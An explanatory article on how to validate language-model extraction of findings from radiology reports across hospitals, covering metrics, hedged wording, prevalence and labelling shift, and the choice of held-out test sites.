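# Validating a language model's extraction of radiology findings across hospitals

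## What is extracted from a radiology report, and what validation has to show

In a radiology report, a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) describes what an X-ray, CT or MRI scan shows, mainly for the doctor who ordered it. The Canadian college of radiologists calls that communication the main purpose of the report, in one of the guidelines compared in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*. So radiologists write prose for a colleague, following the habits of their own department, and a large archive holds millions of these reports. To count something in them, such as last year's cases of collapsed lung, someone first has to turn the prose into data.

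Extraction turns a report's free text into fixed fields, each with a permitted value, such as "pneumothorax: present" (a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall). Hospitals and researchers now often use large language models for this. These are the AI systems behind chatbots, and they take a written instruction and a text and return an answer. Validation tests whether those answers are right. Most teams validate on reports from their own hospital. Showing that the result holds at another hospital, where the radiologists write differently and the patients differ, is a separate and harder task.

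### One report, from text to labels

Most reports have named sections. The history gives the reason for the examination, the findings section describes what the radiologist saw, and the impression sums up what matters most. Even this skeleton varies. In a public collection of 227,835 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) counts an impression in 83.2%. At Stanford nearly every report has an impression, but Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *CheXpert Plus*, found a separate findings section in only 47,328 of 187,711, about a quarter. Here is a short invented report with all three:

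> History: Man, 71. Breathless for three days. Pneumonia last year.
>
> Findings: The heart is enlarged. Small left pleural effusion. Patchy opacity at the left base may represent atelectasis or pneumonia. No pneumothorax. Healed fractures of two right ribs.
>
> Impression: Small left pleural effusion. Left basal opacity, atelectasis versus pneumonia.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, atelectasis is lung tissue that has lost its air, and an opacity is a patch that looks whiter than it should. To extract the findings, someone writes a prompt, the instruction sent to the model with the report. The prompt names each field, defines it in a line, and lists the permitted values (present, absent, uncertain, or not mentioned). It also specifies that the answer should be in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read, with entries such as `"pneumothorax": "absent"`.

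Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, set up their extraction from CT reports on pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung's arteries) this way, and added a schema, a formal list of field names and data types that the output had to fit. Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, went further and restricted the model as it wrote, so that it could choose only allowed options. Without such a restriction, some outputs break the format. These parse failures yield no usable label.

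A radiologist then fills in the same fields from the same text, without seeing the model's answers, and follows a codebook, the written rules for turning wording into labels. The radiologist's answers are the reference labels. For the invented report the comparison might come out like this:

| Finding | Wording in the report | Reference label | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | "The heart is enlarged" | present | present |
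| Pleural effusion | "Small left pleural effusion" | present | present |
| Atelectasis | "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" | uncertain | uncertain |
| Pneumonia | "may represent atelectasis or pneumonia" | uncertain | present |
| Pneumothorax | "No pneumothorax" | absent | absent |
| Rib fracture | "Healed fractures of two right ribs" | present | present |
| Pulmonary oedema | (nothing) | not mentioned | absent |

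Five of the seven fields match. The two wrong answers also fit the format, so checking the format cannot replace comparing the answers with a human reader's.

### Why the wording is hard to label

A program that only searched for the word "effusion" would wrongly flag every report that rules one out. One fix is to look for a nearby "no", as the simple keyword rule in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) does, checking up to 50 characters on either side of each match. Rules of this kind can fail on ordinary sentences. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports that the CheXpert labeller, a much more elaborate set of rules, recorded a fracture in the phrase "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture". Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built that labeller, described in *CheXpert*, to label 224,316 Stanford chest X-rays from their reports. It checks for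 expressions of doubt before negations, because "exclude" normally signals a negation but "cannot exclude pneumothorax" expresses doubt.

Radiologists often express doubt about findings. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) used 1,473 chest X-ray reports containing 14,049 labelled findings, of which 2,066, about one in seven, were tentative. The most common hedge was "or" (373 times), ahead of "likely" and "may". Doctors also differ in how they read these phrases. When six doctors judged which phrase in each of 50 pairs conveyed more certainty, their kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72. For some findings, uncertain mentions outnumber definite positive ones. Irvin and colleagues count 15,658 Stanford studies with uncertain pneumonia and 4,576 with definite pneumonia, so a codebook's rule for uncertain wording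 determines more pneumonia labels than definite statements of pneumonia do.

A model can also mistake old findings for current ones. "Pneumonia last year" in the invented report's history section is true but irrelevant to today's image, and a model that processes the whole report as one text may mark it anyway. Rabaey and colleagues left the history section out of their analysis because it mostly holds symptoms and earlier records. The healed rib fractures are harder to handle because they are visible on today's image. The CheXpert labeller marks "old right rib fractures" as a positive fracture, which is useful for a study of bone health but misleading for an emergency department counting new injuries.

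Reports often do not mention a finding at all. By the CheXpert labeller's count, which Chambon and colleagues reproduce, the reports explicitly rule out an enlarged heart for 5% of images and do not mention heart enlargement for 79%. They explicitly rule out pneumothorax for 25%. Radiologists leave things out for brevity, so an unmentioned finding may still be present, although many studies treat it as absent. Rabaey and colleagues give the example of a report that states "congestive heart failure" and omits the enlarged heart that commonly goes with it.

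Easy reports can hide disagreement on harder ones. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, two automatic labellers agreed on all nine findings in 74.8% of reports, but in only 53.7% of the 914 reports that affirmed or hedged at least one finding.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a model labels 1,000 reports for pleural effusion, and the reference labels put an effusion in 100 of them. The counts, invented again, fall into four cells:

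| | Reference: effusion | Reference: no effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Model: effusion | 90 | 30 |
| Model: no effusion | 10 | 870 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the model marks positive: 90 / 100 = 0.90. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it marks negative: 870 / 900 = 0.97. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the model's positives that are truly positive: 90 / 120 = 0.75. One in four of the effusions in the resulting database would be false, although specificity looks excellent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity,

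F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65 = 0.82.

F1 does not include the 870 correct negatives, but they dominate accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Accuracy here is 960 / 1,000 = 0.96, and a useless model that always answered "no effusion" would still reach 0.90. Accuracy and F1 can also differ in published results. When Fink and colleagues had eight radiologists label the embolism reports, the radiologists' pooled accuracy was 99.5% and their F1 was 0.92.

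These measures need a yes-or-no question, but the fields have four values, so the scorer has to merge some of them. Chambon and colleagues counted "not mentioned" as negative and "uncertain" as positive. Irvin and colleagues instead scored one labeller on the same 1,000 reports with three separate yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the findings, its F1 was 0.95 for detecting that a finding was mentioned, 0.90 for detecting that it was negated and 0.77 for detecting that it was uncertain, so an F1 can't be interpreted without knowing which question was scored.

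### Report truth and image truth

All of this compares the model's output with the radiologist's text, not with the image. If the text doesn't match the image, a model can extract the findings perfectly and its labels can still be a poor guide to what the image shows.

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared labels from images with labels from reports for 500 Stanford chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists labelled the images without the reports, and their majority vote counted as the truth. Another radiologist labelled the report impressions without seeing the images. Kappa between the two sets of labels, averaged over eight conditions, was 0.31 when uncertain labels were resolved in the least favourable way and 0.43 when they were resolved in the most favourable way. Radiologists produced both sets of labels, so no language model contributed to the disagreement.

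Part of the disagreement came from the instructions, which told the report reader to mark only the most specific condition. A report positive for an enlarged heart was therefore left blank for the broader category of enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart together with the structures around it). That probably explains many of the 223 studies in which the image was positive for the broader category and the report label was negative. The average kappa therefore understates how well reports describe images. Pleural effusion is a fairer case, but its kappa was still only 0.51 to 0.61.

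The other reasons lie in how radiologists work. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and radiologists often do not mention an enlarged heart again in each report. They can also see earlier X-rays, so they may write "decreased" oedema where someone looking only at the current image would see none. The report reader had only the impression, and so missed any finding recorded only in the findings section, such as the enlarged heart in the invented report. In one case the radiologist had missed an effusion.

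Chambon and colleagues found the same split when they scored automatic labels. Labels that a program extracted from the impression had an F1 of 0.93 against labels from radiologists who had read the reports, and 0.34 against labels from radiologists who had read the images. The test sets were different and small (339 and 154 studies), but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

A validation therefore has to state whether it judges the extracted findings against the report or the images. Fink and colleagues use the text of the report as their reference standard. That is the right choice for testing extraction, because a model that receives only text should not be penalized for what the radiologist overlooked. Anyone who uses the extracted findings to judge an imaging AI tool, however, has to check them against the images.

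### From rules to prompts, and what the labels are for

Automatic labelling began with hand-written rules. NegEx (2001) used simple search patterns to spot negated findings, and later systems, including the CheXpert labeller, added grammatical analysis and rules for uncertainty. Trained classifiers followed, such as CheXbert (Smit and colleagues), which is built on BERT, an early, small language model. It was trained first on the CheXpert labeller's output for Stanford reports and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. On 687 reports from the Boston hospital, its F1 was 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the CheXpert labeller and 0.805 for a radiologist scored against a colleague. Prompted models need no training on labelled reports. In CheX-GPT, one of the systems that *PromptRad* (2026) reviews, GPT-4 labelled 50,000 reports without any examples, and the developers trained a smaller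 model on those labels. Fink and colleagues found an F1 of 0.98 for the best prompted models and 0.81 for rules, but on reports that radiologists had written into a fixed template, which should be easier to label than free text.

Researchers use the labels to choose patients for studies. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a language model screened 9,622 reports for signs of brain disease, 6,516 cases went on to the next step, and a doctor checked a random 471 of the reports. Researchers also use the labels to train image classifiers. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to fill in templates from reports on collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays, with 98.6% of 61,488 labels correct across internal and external test sets. Hospitals can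 also use the findings to monitor quality, including the performance of imaging tools. The harm from an error depends on the use. A missed brain tumour puts a sick patient in a group meant to be healthy, while a few wrong labels in a very large training set may do little harm.

### The hospital that nobody tested

Studies differ in what they call a validation set or a test set. The *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting guideline for studies that compute measurements from medical images, uses "training set" for the data a system learns from, "validation set" for the data its developers tune it on, and "test set" for the data they check it on. An internal test uses data from the same institutions as the training or tuning data, and an external test uses independent data from different institutions. In *A scoping review of large language model based approaches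 for information extraction*, Reichenpfader, Müller and Denecke found studies that use "test set" and "validation set" interchangeably. A reader therefore has to find out whether a published score comes from data the developers had tuned on, because such a score overstates the system's performance.

A team can use a prompted model without training it on any reports, but someone still writes the prompt and codebook with particular reports in view. A hospital is therefore held out only if its reports played no part in building the model, the prompt or the codebook. Puttkammer and colleagues wrote their prompts and 150 report templates using reports from the Charité in Berlin, then tested the system at a university hospital in Munich. There it picked the best set of templates for 74.4% of 914 reports. On a separate sample of reports with a suitable template, trainee radiologists left 88.7% of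 the filled-in fields unchanged. The reports in *Who labels best?* came from 14 regional hospitals, but these shared a radiology service and a template, and the authors rightly call the study single-centre.

External tests are rare. Reichenpfader and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2023 and found 34 studies of extraction from radiology reports, seven of which tested on another institution's data. Scores generally fell on that data, with F1 dropping by less than one point out of 100 in one case and from 74 to 39 in another. None of these systems was a prompted generative model, so the size of the drops may not carry over to current models, but the reason for testing at other hospitals still applies.

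Testing at a single outside hospital does not establish much, however. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) titled a paper on prediction models *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* covers tests of one statistical model, which predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage, in many groups of patients. The model's average c-statistic was 0.74, but it ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across groups. The c-statistic is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A team would have rejected the model if it had tested only in the worst group, and overstated its accuracy if it had tested only in the best.

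Buyers of extraction models face the same difficulty. Suppose a language model reaches an F1 of 0.95 on chest X-ray reports from three properly held-out hospitals. A fourth hospital wants to run the model on its archive but has no reference labels, and its radiologists, templates and perhaps language are different. It has to decide what the results at the other three hospitals imply about the model's accuracy on its own reports.

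## Why accuracy changes from one hospital to the next

Radiologists at another hospital may write in a different style or language, see different patients, and use codes that only their department understands. Such a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use is called dataset shift. The people who make the reference labels may also interpret the same sentence differently. An unfamiliar abbreviation can make a model miss findings, and a stray symbol can make its whole answer unreadable. A change in the patients can halve the model's precision even if it reads every sentence as well as before.

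### Style and language

Style shift is a difference in how radiologists write, including their layout, vocabulary, abbreviations, hedging and language. One department writes "There is a small left-sided pleural effusion", while another writes "Sm L eff, unch." for the same finding, with "unch." meaning unchanged since the last scan. A classifier trained on the first department's reports has learned to identify the finding from the words "pleural effusion". It does not recognize "eff", so it misses the finding and its sensitivity falls.

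A large prompted model's general training text probably included the abbreviation, but differences in report layout can still cause errors. For example, a prompt telling the model to read only the impression would work at Stanford but leave it with nothing to read in the many Boston reports that lack one.

Differences between hospitals' reports often come from how departments organise their work. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging-large language model Meta AI* (Fang, Nakashima and colleagues, 2025) describes two campuses of the Cleveland Clinic. At the main campus, a trainee specialist drafts each heart MRI report and a staff physician, equally often a cardiologist or a radiologist, revises it. At the Florida campus, staff physicians, mostly radiologists, dictate the reports themselves. Florida's impressions were about a third shorter than the main campus's.

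The extreme case is a hospital that writes its reports in another language. A German radiologist who sees no collapsed lung may write "Kein Nachweis eines Pneumothorax" (no evidence of a pneumothorax). An English keyword rule matches "Pneumothorax" but not the German negation, so it records a pneumothorax. It also misses every pleural effusion, because the German word is "Pleuraerguss".

Large language models handle other languages much better, because their general training text covers many of them. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), Llama 3.1, a model trained mainly on English, handled Dutch reports from a dementia clinic well. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that hospitals can download and run themselves. One task used 300 English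 reports on soft-tissue tumours from Leeds and 327 Dutch ones from Rotterdam. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.76 on the English reports and 0.70 on the Dutch. The Dutch reports were harder for people too, with two readers agreeing with each other at 0.68 on the Dutch and 0.73 on the English, so language may explain little of the gap.

### Local notation that breaks the output

Some departments add their own markers to reports. A radiologist might write "Nodule in the right upper lobe [#1]", where "[#1]" points to an attached image. JSON uses square brackets to enclose lists, so a model that treats the marker as part of its answer's structure can produce invalid JSON. The parse failure may lose every finding in the report, including those in sentences without a marker, and scorers then have to decide whether to count the lost answer as wrong.

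Restricting the output prevents most of this. With that restriction, Puttkammer and colleagues' pipeline returned valid structured output for 96.5% of the 2,186,982 reports in the Munich archive.

### Prevalence shift

"Small apical pneumothorax, chest drain in place" is an everyday sentence in a trauma centre and a rare one in an outpatient clinic. A model may read it correctly in both places and still have much lower precision at the clinic. False positives come from reports without the finding, and the clinic has many more of those for each true case. The relation is

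precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of reports that are truly positive. Take a model with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, and give it 10,000 reports at each of two hospitals:

| | 20% of reports positive | 2% of reports positive |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the finding | 2,000 | 200 |
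| Of these, marked positive | 1,900 | 190 |
| Reports without the finding | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Of these, marked positive | 160 | 196 |
| Precision | 1,900 / 2,060 = 0.92 | 190 / 386 = 0.49 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 0.974 | 0.979 |

Although the model is the same, half of the positive cases in the second hospital's database are false positives. This lower precision reduces F1, but accuracy rises slightly because the second hospital has a larger share of easy negatives. To keep its precision at 0.92 there, the model would need a specificity of 0.998, or about one false alarm in 600 negative reports instead of one in 50.

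The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but in practice they may not. A hospital with fewer cases of a disease often has a larger share of early or doubtful ones, which radiologists describe in vaguer words. Accuracy also depends on the mix of examinations. At Munich, the pipeline of Puttkammer and colleagues picked the best set of report templates for 83.0% of reports on a single body region but only 29.7% of reports that covered several. Reports covering several regions made up 16% of the test, so the overall figure was 74.4%. At a hospital where they made up 40%, the same two rates would give about 62%.

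### Labelling shift

Labelling shift occurs when readers at different hospitals assign different labels to the same wording. One example is "Stable blunting of the left costophrenic angle". The costophrenic angle is the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs, and either fluid or old scarring can fill it in. Readers at one hospital might label this phrase as a pleural effusion, readers at another might label it uncertain, and readers at a third might leave it out as a scar. A model that answers "present" everywhere would be right at the first hospital and wrong at the other two.

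*ChestPheNoT* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate this cause from a change of hospital by reporting scores for several systems on three sets of chest X-ray reports with human labels. Two sets came from the same Boston hospital, but readers labelled them under different schemes. One had 685 reports labelled under the CheXpert labeller's scheme, and the other had 350 labelled under the MAPLEZ scheme, which requires merging some findings into broader categories before scoring. The third set had 200 reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), also labelled under MAPLEZ. The F1 scores below are for findings marked present, on a scale of 0 to 100.

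| System | Boston, CheXpert scheme | Boston, MAPLEZ scheme | NIH, MAPLEZ scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert labeller (rules) | 83.6 | 70.9 | 78.6 |
| CheXbert (trained classifier) | 88.1 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| ChestPheNoT-3B (small model trained on Boston reports) | 84.2 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 72.4 | 72.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (prompted) | 69.0 | 66.5 | 69.9 |

CheXbert's score fell eight points when the labelling scheme changed within one hospital, and fell no further when the hospital also changed. The rule-based system lost almost 13 points under the new scheme and regained about eight at the NIH. The two small prompted models scored poorly everywhere, but their scores barely changed between sets. The sets contain different reports and the NIH set is small, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the scheme's effect on the older systems is too large to dismiss.

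Scores for status (present, absent or uncertain) varied much more. CheXbert fell from 94.8 on the first Boston set to 66.9 on the second and 56.9 at the NIH. Uncertain findings were the hardest for every system that Yu and colleagues examined in detail, and the share of labelled answers marked uncertain rose from 13% in the first set to 26% at the NIH. So labelling shift and prevalence shift probably both contributed.

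The word "stable" is one source of the disagreement. The MAPLEZ readers counted some statements about stability as uncertain, and ChestPheNoT-3B often cited "stable" or "unchanged" as its evidence for that label. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check whether the cited sentences supported the labels, with instructions that stability alone does not make a finding uncertain. Only 42% of the evidence for uncertain findings passed, compared with 89% for present ones. Part of that gap arises because the MAPLEZ readers and the GPT-4.1 instructions followed incompatible rules for "stable".

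The way "maybe" answers are handled also affects measured performance. In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports* (2026), a language model searched reports for side effects of targeted radiotherapy and for signs that the cancer had progressed. The effect was considerable, and it differed between progression near the treated site and progression elsewhere in the body.

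### Synthetic training reports and seven Japanese institutions

Kikuchi, Yamagishi and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*, ran a test in which several of these causes acted together. Privacy rules make it hard to send real reports to a commercial model, and few Japanese radiology reports are public, so the team had GPT-4.1 write the training reports. They varied these by randomly combining attributes such as the radiologist's experience, the reporting style, the body part, the disease and the degree of diagnostic certainty. GPT-4.1-mini then classified every sentence as background, a positive finding, a negative finding, or a continuation of the sentence before. Classifying sentences doesn't fill in fields, but it also requires separating current findings from negations and history.

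The team used 2,670 of the 3,104 usable reports for training, 334 for tuning and 100 for testing. They fine-tuned eight models, meaning they trained existing models further on this one task. Five were small language models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with up to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three were Japanese text classifiers related to BERT. For the external test, the team randomly selected 40 CT reports, all dated 1 October 2024, from each of seven institutions in a national image database. These 280 reports contained 3,477 sentences. Two board-certified radiologists agreed on a label for each sentence in both test sets.

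| | Synthetic test reports | Real reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, range across the eight models | 0.938–0.951 | 0.783–0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B, accuracy | 0.950 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B, sensitivity for positive findings | 0.898 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3 4B, precision for positive findings | 0.957 | 0.952 |
| Share of sentences that state a positive finding | 20.0% | 42.6% |

All eight models' scores fell by a similar amount despite their different designs, which suggests that the data caused the drop rather than a weakness in one model. Qwen3 4B did best on the real reports but still missed more than a quarter of their positive findings.

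Kikuchi and colleagues interpreted the steady precision as a sign that the models had learned the core vocabulary of positive findings, but prevalence explains part of it. Their published counts imply that Qwen3 4B wrongly marked about 1.0% of the sentences that were not positive in the synthetic set and about 2.7% in the real one. Precision hardly changed because positive sentences were also twice as common in the real set. If only 20% of the real sentences had been positive, as in the synthetic set, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 0.87.

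In the error analysis, Qwen3 4B marked ten background sentences as positive findings, and in eight of them it had treated the patient's status or treatment history as something on the current scan. Of nine negative sentences that the model marked positive, four paired the name of a lesion with a weak negation or a statement of stability, such as "unclear" or "maintained reduction". Of 34 continuation sentences marked positive, 14 discussed possible diagnoses for a finding that the report had already described.

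Missed findings were far more common than these false alarms, and the real reports' terse style may explain some of the misses. Synthetic reports averaged 359 characters and real ones 224, with about the same number of sentences, so a typical real sentence was little more than half as long. Average report length ranged from 135 to 339 characters across institutions. Kikuchi and colleagues note that the institutions closest to the synthetic data in length and share of findings did not always have the highest accuracy.

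The language models also sometimes wrote output that could not be parsed as JSON. These parse failures affected between 0.55% and 7.48% of the real sentences, depending on the model, while on the synthetic test only the smallest model had any. One institution had a notably high number. When the team reviewed its 40 reports, every report that failed contained a marker such as "[#1]" or "[#1-2]", a local habit for which the synthetic reports had not prepared the models. The three text classifiers had no parse failures because they assign a category directly instead of writing JSON. The team had left the language models' output unrestricted to see whether they could follow the format unaided, and had also found that restrictions could alter or cut off the text.

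These results don't isolate the effect of changing hospitals. The models were trained on synthetic reports and tested on real ones, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from that change. Kikuchi and colleagues had no real reports from a training hospital to compare with those from the seven test hospitals, although accuracy did differ between institutions. The source of the labels also changed, from GPT-4.1-mini for the training sentences to radiologists for the test sentences. The two agreed on 94.2% of the sentences in the synthetic test set, but nobody measured their agreement on real reports.

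Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, show that training on synthetic reports instead of real ones can lower accuracy substantially, even when the hospital does not change. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B to extract the age of brain haemorrhages from head CT reports, using either 2,000 real reports labelled by GPT-4o or 2,000 reports that GPT-4o wrote after seeing real examples. On 100 real reports from one institution, the model scored an F1 of 0.845 after training on real reports and 0.645 after training on synthetic ones, compared with 0.667 without fine-tuning. The test was small, and two of the four categories had only five or six positive cases, but the gap between real and synthetic training was still clear in the statistical comparison.

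A likely explanation is that generated reports contain too few of the odd phrasings found in real archives. Mansuri and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, because their rare categories were too small to test it. They varied the training data, while Kikuchi and colleagues varied the test data, so the 20 points can't simply be subtracted from the fall in the Japanese study. The 20 points are still a good reason not to treat that fall as the effect of moving between hospitals.

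### How much other systems lost

Most older systems lost accuracy on outside reports. Reichenpfader and colleagues list five drops in F1, one of less than a point, three of about 3, 5 and 13 points, and one of 35. The sizes of these drops are out of date, but the reasons some systems lost much less than others are still useful.

The 3-point fall occurred in a brain-injury extractor that Torres-Lopez, Rovenolt and colleagues built from 3,361 head CT reports at Yale (*Development and Validation of a Model to Identify Critical Brain Injuries*, 2022). A trained model first tags terms such as "subdural", "hemorrhage" and "5 mm", using a dictionary of 469 terms, and hand-written rules then decide whether each injury is present, possible or absent. One version of the tagger had an F1 of 98.8 at Yale, 99.0 at Massachusetts General Hospital and 96.6 at the University of Wisconsin. A version built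 on BERT's design scored 98.2 in Wisconsin. The score for the rules fell from 96.2 at Yale to 92.8 on outside reports, probably because radiologists vary in how they deny or hedge a finding. American radiologists use much the same names for the injuries themselves, such as a subdural haemorrhage.

Swiss results for a harder judgement, how a tumour had responded to treatment, were less stable. In *Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning*, Mottin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) sorted reports into the four outcomes of the standard RECIST criteria: complete response, partial response, stable disease and progression. They trained classical machine-learning models on word frequencies, with separate models for French and German, and tested the model from each of the two French-speaking hospitals on the other's reports. The Lausanne model's accuracy fell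 from 87% on its own hospital's reports to 69% in Geneva, and the Geneva model's fell from 83% to 78% in Lausanne.

The study's design made a drop in accuracy between hospitals likely. Each hospital supplied only about 120 reports, and the Lausanne set contained just 12 complete responses, the category on which the Lausanne model's F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Each model's scores on its own hospital's reports were also inflated, because the team tried seven methods and kept the one that did best on those same reports. Some of the drop is therefore what usually happens when a tuned system is tested on new data, and it might have appeared on new reports from Lausanne too.

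Fang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) to extract 31 heart conditions from MRI reports. The mean F1 was 0.85 on 397 reports from the main campus and 0.78 on 428 from Florida. The Florida average leaves out two conditions that never occurred there. The writing, the patients, and the annotators all changed at once between the two sites. Four people each labelled every report in the main-campus test set and settled differences by vote, while a fifth labelled the Florida reports alone.

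Most of the apparent fall in average F1 between the main campus and Florida came from two findings with only three positive Florida reports between them. Without those two, the remaining 27 findings average 0.86 at the main campus and 0.84 in Florida. For fibrosis (scarring) of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.06. The Florida annotator had marked fibrosis in only two reports, so an F1 that low means the model marked it in about 30 or more reports where the annotator had not. The main-campus annotators had also agreed poorly on fibrosis, with a kappa of 0.29, so the drop looks more like a disagreement over what counts as a mention of fibrosis than a failure to understand Florida's reports. The other finding, thickening of the papillary muscles, which anchor the heart's valves, had an F1 of zero in Florida, where only one report was positive.

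The best evidence that accuracy can hold up at another hospital comes from prompted models. At Washington University, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Machine Learning Models in Identifying Follow-Up Recommendations*, compared 32 methods for spotting reports that recommend further examination. A network trained on the hospital's own reports did best there, with an F1 of 0.979 on impressions. On 2,000 chest X-ray reports from the Boston hospital, GPT-4 with a prompt did best, with 0.969. It also scored 0.973 on 100 of Washington University's CT reports from 2024, written years after the training reports. The best scores at the two hospitals came from different methods, so they don't measure a fall in GPT-4's accuracy, but they show a prompted model working very well on another hospital's text. The task was easy to transfer because radiologists usually state such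 recommendations explicitly.

In Yu and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted model with 72 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on the Boston reports and 81.4 on the NIH reports. Both sets were labelled under the same MAPLEZ scheme, so the change of hospital lowered its score by about one point.

### When to expect a fall

There is little direct evidence on how accuracy changes between hospitals for the strongest models of late 2026. Yu and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Spaanderman and colleagues all used earlier models. The October 2026 test by Puttkammer and colleagues ran a recent open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, on a second hospital's reports, but it has no matching score from Berlin. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated language models on reports from several centres, but for quality checks rather than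 extraction. Evidence is also scarce in pathology, where the review *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* found only one study of breast cancer reports that tested across institutions.

These mechanisms suggest that a system trained on one hospital's labelled reports should lose accuracy elsewhere, and should lose more if it had few examples or learned from synthetic text. A capable prompted model should lose little accuracy when it meets new abbreviations or another widely used language, provided that the prompt fits the layout of the reports and the software enforces the output format. Greater capability does not remove labelling shift, because a report does not show whether local readers count "stable blunting" as an effusion. Someone has to write that rule into the prompt. Precision will also still fall where a finding is rarer, although it will fall less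 for a model with fewer false alarms.

How well accuracy holds up at a new hospital also depends on the finding. Spaanderman and colleagues found that the difficulty of the fields and the variation between human readers affected scores more than model size or prompt style did. Explicit findings with standard names are therefore the most likely to keep their scores, and findings that radiologists hedge or compare with an earlier scan are the least likely.

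For the fourth hospital, an F1 near 0.95 is a reasonable guess for pleural effusion if its patients resemble those of the other three and its radiologists state effusions outright. If it is an outpatient clinic where effusions are ten times rarer, F1 could be far lower even if the model reads the reports just as well. Radiologists often mention pneumonia only as a possibility, so the three earlier scores for it are a poor guide unless the fourth hospital's readers follow the same codebook.

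## Choosing the hospitals and the reports for the test

A fourth hospital can learn from tests at three others only if the testing team chose its hospitals and reports with hospitals outside the test in mind. The team has to make most of these choices before anyone labels a report, because once it has seen the scores, it will be tempted to make choices that raise them.

### Stating the claim

A team should first write down the claim it hopes to make, naming the hospitals, scan types and findings, because the claim determines which reports to collect. For example, it could test the claim that "in English chest X-ray reports on adults from acute hospitals, the system identifies pleural effusion and pneumothorax with an F1 of at least 0.90". A claim as broad as "the system reads radiology reports accurately" can't be tested, because no sample represents all radiology reports.

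The test set needs enough reports of each scan type that the claim covers. Puttkammer and colleagues drew 1,000 reports at random from the Munich archive, which covers five types of imaging. The 914 that they scored included 602 X-ray reports but only 10 from interventional radiology (procedures guided by imaging). The system picked the best templates for five of those ten, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76% (the 95% confidence interval). The test therefore supports a claim about X-ray reports but hardly any claim about interventional procedures.

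Excluding reports also narrows the claim. The team left out 46 reports that combined two types of imaging. If the system had failed on all of them, its success rate would have been 680 of 960, or 71% instead of 74%. The difference is small in Munich, but the exclusion would matter at a hospital where radiologists routinely dictate an X-ray and an ultrasound together.

The claim needs a separate result for each finding. Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a trade publication, describes a comparison across several centres in which models did worse on pneumonia than on fractures or liver metastases. An average over all three would have hidden the weaker performance on pneumonia.

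### Keeping hospitals untouched and freezing the system

The team then divides its hospitals. Reports from development hospitals may shape anything, including the prompt, the codebook and the choice of model. Nobody working on the system reads reports from the held-out hospitals until the system is finished. A prompted model has many parts that are easy to change, so "finished" needs a dated record of:

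- the full prompt, including any example reports
- the exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind a name
- the settings, such as randomness, reasoning effort and restrictions on the output
- the program that reads the answers, the number of retries and the scoring rule for parse failures
- the codebook, the rule for merging "uncertain" and "not mentioned", and any cut-off that turns a probability into a yes or no.

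Even a small change to the system after opening the test reports can bias the result. Puttkammer and colleagues tried three levels of reasoning effort on 111 Munich reports that the system had treated as covering several examinations, and the system picked the best templates for 45, 47 and 41 of them. They reported this as a side experiment and kept the lowest level for their main result. If they had switched to the level that scored 47, they would have tuned the system on its own test, for a gain that could easily be due to chance.

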